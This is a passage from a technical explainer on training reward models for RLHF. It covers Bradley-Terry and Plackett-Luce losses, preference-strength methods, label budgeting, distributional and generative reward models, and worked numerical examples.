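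If GPT-4o wrongly preferred pasta answer C to A, but the reward model scored C at 0 and A at 2, the difference would be −2. A strongly negative difference suggests that the label conflicts with the patterns in most other labels. The researchers automatically reverse the labels with the most negative differences and send the next group to people. They keep the labels with large positive differences and leave out some of the uncertain ones in between. They then train a new reward model and repeat the process.

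The table shows their results on two existing datasets, with human labels for 6% of the chat pairs and 7% of the summary pairs. The win rates compare policies trained with DPO against a supervised model, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.

| | Chat | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of GPT-4o's labels | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| Accuracy of the reward model after human corrections | 89.6% | 88.0% |
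| Win rate with GPT-4o's labels only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| Win rate with the same number of human labels on random pairs | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| Win rate with human labels on selected pairs | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| Win rate with human labels on every pair | 55.7% | 60.2% |

A few human corrections can have little effect among thousands of model labels, so Xu and colleagues included each human label four times in the training data. In a five-round test on the chat dataset, the full method, which also removes uncertain pairs, reached 87.7% accuracy. Without the repetition and the removal, it reached 75.8%, about the same as with no human labels.

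At $0.50 per human label and $0.01 per model label, labelling 100,000 pairs this way would cost about $4,000, compared with $50,000 for human labels alone. But the savings may be smaller with ordinary annotators, because the human labels in Xu and colleagues' test were probably much more consistent than usual, which would make the corrections unusually reliable. A new reward model trained on the corrected model's labels for the whole chat dataset reached 91.8% accuracy, compared with 76% to 79% for Lee and colleagues' reward models trained on human labels for helpfulness and summaries.

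*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) adds a limit on the error rate. It gives each item an uncertainty score and sets two cut-offs. A cheap model labels items below the first, a slower reasoning model labels those between the two, and people label the rest. To set the cut-offs, the method compares the models' answers with human labels on a random sample, then chooses the cheapest cut-offs that keep an upper estimate of the error rate below the limit.

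Suppose the limit is 5% and the labels in the sample have an error rate of 3%. With 1,000 human-labelled items, the upper estimate at 95% confidence is about 3.9%, so the cut-offs are acceptable. With 100 items, it is about 5.8%, so people have to label more of the items. On MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, the method cut labelling costs by 78.51% while keeping errors below 5%.

The method is harder to apply to preference pairs because Zeng and colleagues treat the human label as correct. If annotators err at random on 16% of pairs, then even with a perfect model, the method could send the model at most about 31% of pairs before measured disagreement passed 5%. Developers would need carefully checked labels for the random sample or would have to accept a disagreement limit above 5%.

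*Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) argues against dividing queries equally among judges, because a small specialised model may be more reliable than an expensive general one on some subjects. The paper's method estimates how much each judge's scores vary on each question, and uses that and the price to choose where to spend the next query.

### More prompts or more candidates per prompt?

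Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, give a theoretical argument for using more prompts. They study how accurately a sample of outputs measures a policy's average score. With n prompts and K outputs per prompt, the bound on the sampling error is proportional to

1/√n + 1/√(nK).

With 10,000 outputs from 10,000 prompts, the sum is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With four outputs from each of 2,500 prompts, it is 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.03. The first term depends only on the number of prompts, so more outputs per prompt don't reduce it.

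This changes if a new prompt costs more than another output. The best K is then roughly the cost of a prompt divided by the cost of an output, raised to the power 2/3, so if a prompt costs eight times as much as an output, K is about four outputs per prompt. But the result applies to policy outputs scored by a reward model, where one output per prompt can be enough. Training a reward model on comparisons between answers to the same prompt requires at least two candidates, and the paper gives no rule for dividing preference labels.

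*Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages* (2026) compared ways of distributing a fixed number of labels when training search models. One relevant passage was labelled for every query, two for half the queries, three for a third, or four for a quarter. The quality of the top search results fell as the number of labels per query rose. The paper recommends covering more queries when labels are expensive, and increasing both the number of queries and the labels per query when labels are cheap.

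The same is likely to hold for reward models, because several comparisons from one prompt share the same subject and often the same misjudgement. But rankings save reading time. An annotator who ranks four answers to one prompt produces six pairs, while getting six pairs from six different prompts means reading six prompts and twelve answers. Ranking is therefore more attractive when prompts are long or experts have to write them.

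When prompts are plentiful, a sensible use of the $50,000 is to collect 100,000 prompts, sample several candidates for each, and pay for one comparison per prompt, as in Yang and colleagues' experiments.

Some money is also worth keeping for later batches. Tang and colleagues show that the error from an imperfect reward model is at most the model's typical error on its training data multiplied by a factor that grows as the policy moves away from that data. More labels of the original kind can reduce the typical error, but halving it might take four times as many labels if the error falls with the square root of their number. Labels on the policy's newer outputs can reduce the factor instead. Developers have to plan for these batches early because, as Lambert warns, suppliers can't always accommodate a delay.

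## Fitting a scoring model to comparisons

Once the pairs have labels, developers fit the reward model r(x, y) to them.

### Turning a language model into a scorer

For each token, a language model computes a *hidden state*, a list of numbers that depends on all the text up to that point. The linear layer that developers put in place of the next-word layer turns this list into a single score. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, write the result as

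r(x, y) = h · w.

Here h is the hidden state at the token that marks the end of the answer, and w is a list of weights, one for each entry of h. The score is the sum h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + ⋯. Training usually adjusts the whole network as well as w.

The end token matters because these models process text from left to right. Partway through pasta answer C, the hidden state reflects the correct physics but not the wrong advice that follows. Only the last hidden state depends on the whole answer. Shorter answers in a batch have filler tokens after them, so Lambert's example code finds the last real token.

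Huo and colleagues give an example in which the reward model RM-Mistral-7B scores two answers to a question about what mitochondria do. It gives 1.23 to a short correct answer and −0.92 to a longer one that wrongly describes mitochondria as building proteins. The difference of 2.15 is the meaningful quantity, since neither score means much alone.

### The Bradley-Terry likelihood and its loss

The Bradley-Terry model gives every candidate a positive strength and assumes that candidate i beats candidate j with probability p_i / (p_i + p_j). Writing each strength as e^r lets the score r be any number, positive or negative. Dividing top and bottom by e^(r_i) then gives

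P(i beats j) = e^(r_i) / (e^(r_i) + e^(r_j)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the logistic function, also called the sigmoid. For the mitochondria answers σ(2.15) is 0.90, so the model predicts that annotators would choose the correct answer nine times out of ten.

Sun and colleagues describe assumptions that lead to this formula. Every candidate has a fixed true value, and each annotator adds a personal error to each value and picks the larger total. If the difference between the two errors follows a standard logistic distribution, which looks much like a bell curve, the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. If the difference is normally distributed, they follow the older Thurstone model. In both cases the size of the annotators' errors sets the unit of the score, so more careful annotators produce wider score gaps between the same answers.

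To fit the model, developers look for the weights that make the observed labels most probable. They take the logarithm of each label's probability, reverse the sign and average over all pairs, so each pair contributes

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

Let Δ be the chosen answer's score minus the rejected answer's. The derivative of the loss is −(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the chosen score and +(1 − σ(Δ)) with respect to the rejected one. Each training step therefore pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down equally, in proportion to 1 − σ(Δ), the probability the model gave to the rejected answer being preferred. This probability is 0.05 when the chosen answer leads by 3, 0.50 when the two are level, and 0.95 when the chosen answer trails by 3.

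Sports leagues and chatbot rankings use the same model to estimate a separate strength for each competitor. Sun and colleagues cite a chatbot ranking in which 130 models took part in more than 1.7 million comparisons, over 26,000 per model. Most candidates in a preference dataset appear in only one comparison, which is too little data to estimate each score separately. The reward model instead computes every score from shared features, so a label on one pasta answer also affects the scores of similar answers. Sun and colleagues prove that a neural network fitted to such features approaches the true reward, apart from an added constant, as comparisons accumulate, provided the true reward is smooth enough.

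### Four answers and six pairs

Suppose that, partway through training, the model scores the pasta answers A, B, C and D at 1.2, 0.5, 0.3 and −1.0. The annotator ranked them in that order, which yields six pairs.

| Pair | Gap Δ | Predicted chance of the label | Loss | Force, 1 − σ(Δ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.7 | 0.67 | 0.403 | 0.33 |
| A over C | 0.9 | 0.71 | 0.341 | 0.29 |
| A over D | 2.2 | 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.10 |
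| B over C | 0.2 | 0.55 | 0.598 | 0.45 |
| B over D | 1.5 | 0.82 | 0.201 | 0.18 |
| C over D | 1.3 | 0.79 | 0.241 | 0.21 |

The average loss is 0.315. The closest pair, B and C, has the largest gradient because the model gives that label the lowest probability. The forces on each answer add up to +0.72 for A, +0.30 for B, −0.53 for C and −0.50 for D. The downward force on C is slightly larger than on D, even though D is the worse answer, because D's score is already well below the others.

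If an annotator had mistakenly ranked C above A, the gap for that label would be −0.9, the loss 1.24 and the force 0.71. Because this wrong label contradicts the model's scores, it would affect the next training step more than any of the six correct labels.

InstructGPT's rankings covered up to nine answers per prompt, which gave up to 36 pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted within a single pass through the data. Each answer appeared in up to eight pairs, so the model was trained on the same text in up to eight separate updates. They solved this by putting all the pairs from one prompt into the same batch, where they contribute to a single update. The model also processes each answer only once this way.

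They divided each prompt's total loss by its number of pairs. Lambert points out that prompts with more answers would otherwise dominate training. A prompt with nine answers would count six times as much as one with four.

### Fitting a whole ranking at once

Because the pairs from one ranking are not independent, the *Plackett-Luce* model assigns a probability to the whole ranking instead. It assumes that the annotator picks the best of all the answers, then the best of those that remain, and so on, each time with a probability proportional to e^r:

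P(A, B, C, D) = [e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))] × [e^(r_B) / (e^(r_B) + e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))] × [e^(r_C) / (e^(r_C) + e^(r_D))].

With the scores above, the three factors are 0.497, 0.490 and 0.786. Their product is 0.191 and the loss is −log 0.191 = 1.655. Multiplying the six pair probabilities instead gives 0.151, because this counts some information twice. With two answers, Plackett-Luce reduces to Bradley-Terry.

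*Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) proves that both methods converge on the right scores when annotators rank in this way. It also proves that fitting the whole ranking makes better use of the data, giving estimates that vary less around the true scores when there are enough rankings. The advantage is less certain with real annotators, who might well pick out the worst answer first. According to Lambert, the developers of the Starling models used a loss of this kind, but no variant has replaced the pairwise loss as standard practice.

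### Using the strength of a preference

The plain loss ignores how much better annotators say an answer is. Developers have tried three simple changes to account for this. The table applies them to the pair A over C, which has a gap of 0.9 and the label "significantly better". The settings come from *Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues, 2026).

| Method | Loss | Force at Δ = 0.9 | Best-fitting gap |
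|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | −log σ(Δ) | 0.29 | No limit |
| Margin, m = 3 | −log σ(Δ − m) | 0.89 | No limit |
| Scaling, m = 3 | −m · log σ(Δ) | 0.87 | No limit |
| Soft label, p = 0.95 | −p · log σ(Δ) − (1 − p) · log σ(−Δ) | 0.24 | 2.94 |

A margin of 3 shifts the curve, so the chosen answer's score must lead by more than 3 before the model gives the label a probability above 0.5. Multiplying the loss by 3 has the same effect as counting the pair three times. A soft label gives a probability p that the chosen answer is better, which sets a target gap between the two scores, including when a judge model supplies the label. Setting p to 0.85, 0.75 and 0.65 for progressively weaker preferences gives target gaps of 1.73, 1.10 and 0.62.

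Meta used margins for Llama 2 but dropped them for Llama 3. Lambert reports that this was because the improvement shrank as Meta scaled up. This is some evidence that preference strength matters less when there is more data, though it comes from only one company.

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers have to guess the values of m and p. They propose learning them through ordinal regression, a standard statistical method for ordered categories. Thresholds divide the possible gaps into intervals, one for each label, including a middle interval for ties. If a label's interval runs from t_low to t_high, its probability is

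P(label) = σ(t_high − Δ) − σ(t_low − Δ).

For instance, suppose the thresholds are 0.5, 1.5 and 3, along with their negatives, and A scores 0.9 higher than C. The model then predicts "A significantly better" 11% of the time, "A better" 25%, "A slightly better" 24%, a tie 20%, and some preference for C 20%. Training adjusts the thresholds together with the scores.

The researchers fitted three language models of 7 or 8 billion parameters to HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, then tested them on RewardBench and RM-Bench, two benchmarks in which a reward model should score the better answer higher. The next table shows the results averaged over the six combinations of model and dataset.

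| Method | RewardBench | RM-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Learned symmetric thresholds | 78.5% | 63.8% |
| Scaling | 76.8% | 62.0% |
| Margin | 75.4% | 62.8% |
| Soft label | 73.8% | 59.9% |

Learned thresholds did best on average, but they beat all three simpler methods in only seven of the twelve individual comparisons. These comparisons leave out the plain loss, so they don't measure how much the strength labels helped. In a separate test with one model, learned thresholds made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for the plain loss.

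In that test, the average gap on the wrongly ordered pairs also fell, from 3.83 to 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues take this as a sign that the remaining errors are mild. But part of the drop may only reflect a smaller scale, because their method penalises large thresholds and so tends to keep all scores small. Dividing each model's errors by its typical gap would give a fairer comparison.

Two labelling companies may use "slightly better" differently. In the researchers' noise test, shifting labels by one level hardly affected accuracy, even when they shifted all of them, because the thresholds moved to compensate. Two companies with different habits would probably need separate sets of thresholds.

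### Ratings and wins as separate targets

If annotators rate each answer, developers can skip comparisons and use ordinary regression, minimising (r(x, y) − rating)². The scores then have a fixed zero and unit, and when annotators disagree, the best-fitting score is their average rating. But regression also has the drawbacks of ratings, including inconsistent use of the scale and equal ratings for answers when an annotator prefers one of them.

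Sun and colleagues suggest the simpler approach of breaking up the pairs and training an ordinary classifier to predict whether each answer won or lost. In the pasta ranking, A wins three comparisons out of three, B two, C one and D none. An answer's score is the classifier's log-odds that it wins. B's two-thirds chance of winning gives it a score of log 2, or 0.69.

A scoring model can also be trained as a classifier that predicts whether an answer won or lost its comparison. The argument for this is that best-of-n needs only the right order, while the Bradley-Terry model also estimates win probabilities, which is harder. Any standard classifier can be used, including decision trees. Sun and colleagues report that the method worked well in tests totalling more than 12,000 runs, covering six language models and several levels of label noise. Its weakness is that a win depends on the opponent.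 If all of an answer's rivals in the data are excellent, it is labelled "lost" however good it is. Random pairing reduces this problem, but actively selecting close pairs could make it worse.

### What comparisons leave undetermined

Adding 5 to the scores of all four pasta answers doesn't change the gaps between them, so the predicted preferences stay the same. If annotators only compare answers to the same prompt, developers could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing the loss. The labels therefore provide no basis for concluding that a pasta answer with a score of 1.2 is better than a poem with a score of 0.8, or for keeping every answer that scores above 1. That would require ratings, or comparisons between answers to different prompts.

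The constant doesn't affect best-of-n selection, because it is the same for every candidate answer to a prompt. It also cancels out of the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. Before reinforcement learning, Ouyang and colleagues shifted all scores so that annotator-written answers had a mean score of zero. This fixes one overall constant but leaves the differences between prompts arbitrary.

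The scale of the scores is another matter. Multiplying every score by 3 preserves the ranking, so best-of-n picks the same answer. But the best policy under a KL penalty is proportional to ρ(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so tripling the scores has the same effect as cutting the penalty to a third. Take the reference policy from the first section and set β to 1:

| | Reference policy | Best policy, original scores | Best policy, scores × 3 |
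|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 38% | 76% |
| B | 30% | 29% | 14% |
| C | 40% | 31% | 10% |
| D | 10% | 2% | under 0.1% |

Two reward models with the same accuracy can need quite different values of β. Developers who replace a reward model should check the spread of the new model's scores before reusing the old value.

In principle, the labels determine the scale of the scores. If annotators prefer A to C 71% of the time, the best-fitting gap between their scores is 0.9. But most pairs have only one label, and a model that already orders the training pairs correctly can always reduce its loss by scaling up the scores. Doubling the four pasta scores lowers the average loss from 0.315 to 0.170 without changing the order. Afsharrad and colleagues prove the same for their method and prevent it by penalising large thresholds.

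Some training methods rescale the scores so that their arbitrary zero point and scale don't matter. For Nemotron-Cascade, Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, subtracted the group's average score from each answer's score, and divided by the group's standard deviation. As a result, eight answers with nearly equal scores produce as strong a training signal as eight with very different scores. Wang and colleagues also wanted to penalize answers that mixed languages. Because the scores had no natural minimum, they gave these answers the lowest score in the batch minus 10.

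### Pooling people who want different things

The Bradley-Terry model treats disagreement as random error around one true score. When annotators have different values, the fitted score is a compromise. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the fitted scores rank answers by their *Borda count*, the average probability of beating another answer in the pool. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs and a model flexible enough to fit any scores.

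The example is a chatbot that advises American students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. For the minority who qualify, the information could make the difference in whether they can afford to go. The table gives invented values for three answers and assumes that 80% of users are in the well-off group.

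| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Borda count | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to plan campus visits | 5 | −4 | 3.2 | 80% | 0.70 |
| How to apply for a Pell Grant | 4 | 10 | 5.2 | 60% | 0 |
| General encouragement | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | −1.89 |

The advice on campus visits beats each of the other answers 80% of the time. The grant advice always beats general encouragement, but it beats the campus advice only 20% of the time. The fitted reward model therefore ranks the campus advice first, although it is the worst of the three for low-income students and has a lower average value than the grant advice. Raising the grant advice's value to those students from 10 to 1,000 would not change the comparisons or the ranking, because a comparison records which answer someone prefers but not how much more they value it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that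 no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons alone, however many there are.

Borda count can also depart from majority rule. If the first group made up 60% of users, the campus advice would have a Borda count of 60% and the grant advice 70%, so the grant advice would come first even though most users prefer the campus advice. This happens only because the candidates include general encouragement, which the grant advice beats. The choice of candidates can therefore change which of two good answers gets the higher score.

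It can also give annotators a reason to lie. The 60% could claim to prefer general encouragement to the grant advice. The grant advice would then drop to 40%, and the campus advice would win with 60%. This incentive matters even if no annotator is so calculating.

The fitted order matches the order of average values if annotators' errors are independent and have the same distribution for every answer. The order can be wrong when a difference between people affects some answers much more than others, as income does here. Siththaranjan and colleagues acknowledge that counting extreme preferences in full is also risky, because a small group with very strong views could then decide the outcome.

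### Predicting a spread of scores

Their remedy is a reward model that outputs a distribution of scores for each answer. One version predicts a mean μ and a standard deviation s. For a pair in which annotators chose answer a over answer b, the loss is

−log Φ( (μ_a − μ_b) / √(s_a² + s_b²) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The other version predicts a probability for each of several evenly spaced scores. The spread represents disagreement that would remain even with unlimited data. An ensemble of reward models, by contrast, usually measures uncertainty caused by too little data.

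The researchers tested this on Anthropic's data about helpful and harmless answers. Annotators had judged half of the pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness, but the reward model's training data doesn't identify which pairs are which. The text could explain 89% of the variation in scores for a model trained on the helpfulness labels, 77% for one trained on the harmlessness labels, and 53% for one trained on both. The drop shows that the method detected the mixture of standards without being given any information about it.

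Developers can then select answers by a low percentile of the distribution, which favours answers that score acceptably by every standard. Suppose answer A has a mean of 1.0 and a standard deviation of 0.3, and answer B has a mean of 1.4 and a standard deviation of 1.0. B has the higher mean, but its first percentile is −0.93, while A's is 0.30.

The researchers tried this on *jailbreaks*, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful answers. Each test pair contained a safe answer and a harmful one.

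| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful answer | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the mean | Both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, scored by the first percentile | Both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Evenly spaced scores, scored by the mean | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
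| Evenly spaced scores, scored by the first percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring answers by the first percentile roughly halved the standard model's rate of preferring harmful answers and lowered accuracy by two points. The improvement comes from the cautious scoring rule, since both distributional models did worse than the standard one when scored by their means. These figures measure the reward model's preferences, and the researchers expect a policy trained on its scores to show the same preferences. Scoring by a low percentile will probably also favour bland answers that nobody dislikes. Where developers know which standard each label follows, they can train a separate reward model for each standard and choose openly how to combine them.

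### A recent recipe

Wang and colleagues give full settings for the reward model behind Nemotron-Cascade. They started from Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which can already follow instructions, and trained it with the plain Bradley-Terry loss. Training took one pass over the 82,000 pairs, only about 320 updates, using the AdamW optimiser with a batch size of 256 and a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁶.

About 46,000 of the pairs came from HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, excluding HelpSteer3's ties. For most or all of the rest, the researchers had a stronger model write the worse answer. They rewrote each prompt so that it was slightly off topic, had the stronger model answer the altered prompt, and paired that answer with a weaker model's answer to the original. The reward model then can't succeed just by picking the more polished answer. Asking strong models directly for subtly wrong answers didn't work.

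One pass over the data, or *epoch*, is the most common choice, according to Lambert. Wang and colleagues tried longer training and found one epoch best, and Ouyang and colleagues also saw overfitting after the first. Wrong labels help explain this. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that 16% of labels are wrong, and that the model scores the better output in every pair higher by the same amount.

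| Gap | Force from each correct label | Force from each wrong label | Wrong labels' share of the total force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 32% |
| 1.66 | 0.16 | 0.84 | 50% |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 63% |

At a gap of 1.66, the gradients from correct and wrong labels cancel out. The training loss can then fall further only if the model starts to treat the mislabelled pairs differently from the others, which mostly means memorising them. It can't do this on the first pass through the data because it hasn't seen the pairs yet, but a network with billions of parameters often can on the second.

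The rule has exceptions. Afsharrad and colleagues trained all their models for eight epochs on datasets from the same family. They chose their settings after a search, but the paper's main comparisons don't include a one-epoch run. Developers can check how many epochs suit their own data by measuring the loss on held-out pairs during training. Loss is a more sensitive warning of overfitting than accuracy, because stretching the scores raises the loss on wrongly ordered pairs even when no pair changes order.

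### The starting model and its size

Wang and colleagues also compared different starting models, with the following accuracy on RewardBench.

| Starting model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 7B | 92.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 14B | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 32B | 93.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Instruct, 72B | 95.2% |
| WorldPM, 72B | 94.1% |
| Qwen3, 14B, reasoning switched off | 91.7% |
| Qwen3, 14B, reasoning switched on | 46.4% |

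Making the reward model ten times larger removed about 40% of the errors. Wang and colleagues also found that larger reward models handled unfamiliar answers from the policy better, an ability this benchmark doesn't measure.

WorldPM is a Qwen2.5 model with extra training on 15 million preference pairs. It did better early in training, but the ordinary instruction-following model later slightly overtook it. The newer Qwen3 models did worse than Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Wang and colleagues suggest that Qwen3's developers had optimised it for mathematics and code at the expense of general preferences. That may explain the small deficit with reasoning switched off. But 46.4% is worse than guessing on pairs, which looks more like a mismatch between the model's expected format and the training data than a lack of ability.

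Larger reward models have not always been better. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues chose a 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT because training one with 175 billion parameters could be unstable and needed far more computing. Data can also matter more than size, as Skywork's results show. A sensible approach is to compare small models first and move to a larger one only once the data and settings work.

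### When the fitted score is accurate

Zhu and colleagues give conditions under which fitting is bound to succeed. They assume that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that the true reward is a weighted sum of d known features. Training only has to find the weights. With n comparisons, the typical error in the fitted gaps, measured over pairs like those in the data, is at most

C · √((d + log(1/δ)) / n)

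with probability 1 − δ, where C is a constant. Four times as many comparisons therefore halve the bound.

The guarantee covers the kinds of pairs that annotators saw, but a policy that looks for the highest score may choose an answer they rarely compared. Suppose annotators compared A and B thousands of times, but compared a fifth answer, E, with B only once, and E won by chance although it was worse. The best-fitting score for E is then very high, and a policy that always picks the top score will choose it. Further comparisons between A and B don't correct this. Zhu and colleagues prove that, however large n is, there are problems in which such a policy falls short of the best one by at least 0.1 in true reward on average.

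They recommend pessimism, which means judging an answer by the low end of its plausible range:

| | Fitted score | Uncertainty | Pessimistic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.2 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| E | 3.0 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

The pessimistic policy chooses A. Under an assumption about which answers the data cover, Zhu and colleagues prove that the policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, which is close to the best possible rate.

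Zhu and colleagues keep the features fixed in their main analysis. Ordinary training changes the whole network, so developers can't calculate a real reward model's uncertainty this neatly. Zhu and colleagues suggest that a KL penalty like InstructGPT's can play a similar role, but it is a rough substitute because annotators may never have compared the kinds of answers that are common under the reference policy.

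## Reward models that write a judgement or score each step

The reward models described so far take a finished answer and return one number. A *generative reward model* writes text instead, usually some reasoning followed by a verdict or a score. A *process reward model* scores each step of a solution, and sometimes the whole solution too.

### From one token to written reasons

The simplest generative reward model is a judge trained on labelled pairs to name the better output with a single token, "A" or "B". *GRAM* (Wang, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses the ordinary language-modelling loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct letter. The judge's verdicts then serve as the reward, so developers don't need a separate scoring model.

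This loss is closely related to the Bradley-Terry loss, with the model's raw outputs for the two letters, Z_A and Z_B, in place of scores. The probability of "A" is σ(Z_A − Z_B), so when A is the better answer the loss is −log σ(Z_A − Z_B). GRAM also gives the wrong letter a target probability of 0.1, which works like a soft label. The loss is then lowest when Z_A − Z_B is log(0.9 / 0.1), or about 2.2.

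Each raw output depends on both candidates, unlike a scalar score, so the model can check one answer against the other. This helps when the answers conflict on a fact. But the model's verdicts can be inconsistent. It can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which is impossible for a model that gives each answer a fixed score.

Most recent generative reward models write out their reasoning before the verdict. For example, a model can work through the physics in pasta answer C before judging its advice. Labelled pairs contain verdicts but usually no reasoning, so developers train these models in two stages. In the imitation stage, a language model writes several judgements of each pair, and developers train the reward model to imitate those whose verdict matches the label. In the reinforcement learning stage, the reward model writes its own judgements and receives a reward whenever the verdict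 matches the label. Neither stage checks the reasoning, so a judgement with the right verdict counts equally whether its reasoning is good or bad.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared these methods on a 4-billion-parameter model that chose between short stories. Before training, the model agreed with the reference labels 60.0% of the time. Imitating its own successful judgements raised agreement to 60.7%, imitating a larger model's reasoning raised it to 64.7%, and reinforcement learning to 83.2%.

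### DeepSeek-GRM

*Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes DeepSeek-GRM, a reward model from the company DeepSeek. The main version starts from Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters. It reads a state and any number of candidates, writes a list of weighted criteria, criticises each candidate, and gives each one a whole-number score from 1 to 10.

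In one example, a student asks for a behavioural neuroscience exam review that uses analogies. The model gives 30% of the weight to the depth of the analogies, 30% to coverage, 20% to clarity and 20% to engagement. It rates the second answer's analogies as more creative and scores the first answer 8 and the second 9, which agrees with the label. A scalar model that the researchers trained on largely the same data scores the first answer higher, at 0.47 to 0.32.

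Written criteria improve a model's judgements only if the criteria are good. On a set of difficult chat comparisons, GPT-4o was right 76.1% of the time without written criteria and 75.9% with criteria it wrote itself. Accuracy rose to 77.8% when the researchers kept only criteria that had already led to correct verdicts. Selecting criteria this way requires knowing the answer, so training aims to teach the model to write such criteria unaided.

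For the imitation stage, an earlier DeepSeek model wrote three judgements for each prompt. The researchers discarded any judgement that failed to give the best candidate the highest score, and dropped prompts as too easy if all three judgements were right. They also collected judgements from the model after telling it which candidate was best. In some of these, the model skipped the reasoning and just gave the known answer, especially on reasoning tasks. The training set combined 186,000 judgements with about 1.07 million general instruction examples. Leaving out the general examples lowered the average benchmark score from 68.8 to 63.3.

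The reinforcement learning stage used 237,000 examples. For each one, the model wrote four judgements. A judgement earned +1 if it scored the best candidate above all the others and −1 if not, including when there was a tie for first. The researchers used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which rescales the rewards within each group, as Nemotron-Cascade's developers did with their scores. If three judgements are right and one is wrong, the right ones get +0.58 each and the wrong one gets −1.73. If all four are right, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that example, which is another reason to remove easy prompts. A fairly strong KL penalty (β = 0.08) kept training stable. With weaker penalties, the model tended to fail on a few parts of the benchmarks.

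The two stages took 19.2 and 15.6 hours on 128 A100 processors. Reinforcement learning raised the average score from 68.8 to 69.9, a far smaller gain than in Raychev and colleagues' test. Raychev and colleagues' reward model only had to learn how a single reference model judged one kind of story, because that model supplied both the training and test labels. DeepSeek's benchmarks come from several sources and cover chat, safety, mathematics and code.

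### Sampling several judgements

A generative model writes a different judgement each time it samples, so developers can combine several, whereas a scalar model gives the same score every time. Liu and colleagues shuffle the candidates before each judgement and add up the scores. If four judgements score pasta answers A and C at 8–7, 7–8, 9–5 and 8–8, the totals are 32 and 28. These totals also allow finer distinctions than a single score from 1 to 10.

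Some judgements are poor, so the researchers trained a second reward model to predict whether a judgement had identified the best candidate. This *meta reward model* is a scalar model that scores every judgement, and only the higher-scoring half count towards the total. But it makes mistakes too. In a comparison of two functions, only the second was correct. One judgement criticised both and scored them 8 and 8. Another attributed the first function's error to the second and scored them 9 and 5. The meta reward model rated the wrong verdict well above the tie, giving them 1.3 and −15.8 respectively.

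The table shows average scores over four benchmarks.

| Judgements | Simple voting | Voting with the meta reward model |
|---|---|---|
| 1, choosing the likeliest token each time | 69.9 | |
| 1, sampled at random | 67.9 | |
| 8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| 32 | 71.0 | 72.8 |

The paper reports gains of 3.1 points from 32 votes and 4.9 points with the meta reward model, both measured against a single randomly sampled judgement. But developers who want only one judgement would have the model pick the most likely token each time, and against that baseline the gains are 1.1 and 2.9 points. Most of the gain from simple voting therefore offsets the randomness of sampling.

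The paper also argues that sampling several judgements can be a better use of computing than using a larger model. On RewardBench, voting over 32 judgements from the 27-billion-parameter model scored 88.5%, compared with 88.4% for one judgement from a 671-billion-parameter version. However, the larger model had no reinforcement learning and trained on only 50,000 selected judgements, so the comparison favours the smaller one.

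### Scoring against a rubric

DeepSeek-GRM writes weights for its criteria, but no formula applies them. The model reads its own list and decides on a score. Developers who want more control can judge each criterion separately and combine the results themselves. *Seeing the Forest and the Trees* (2026), a survey not yet peer reviewed, gives the usual formula:

r = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where sᵢ is the result for criterion i, often 0 or 1, and wᵢ is its weight. Here is a rubric for the pasta question:

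| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the cook to boil the pasta for longer | 5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Says that water boils at a lower temperature | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses fewer than 40 words | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Score | | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

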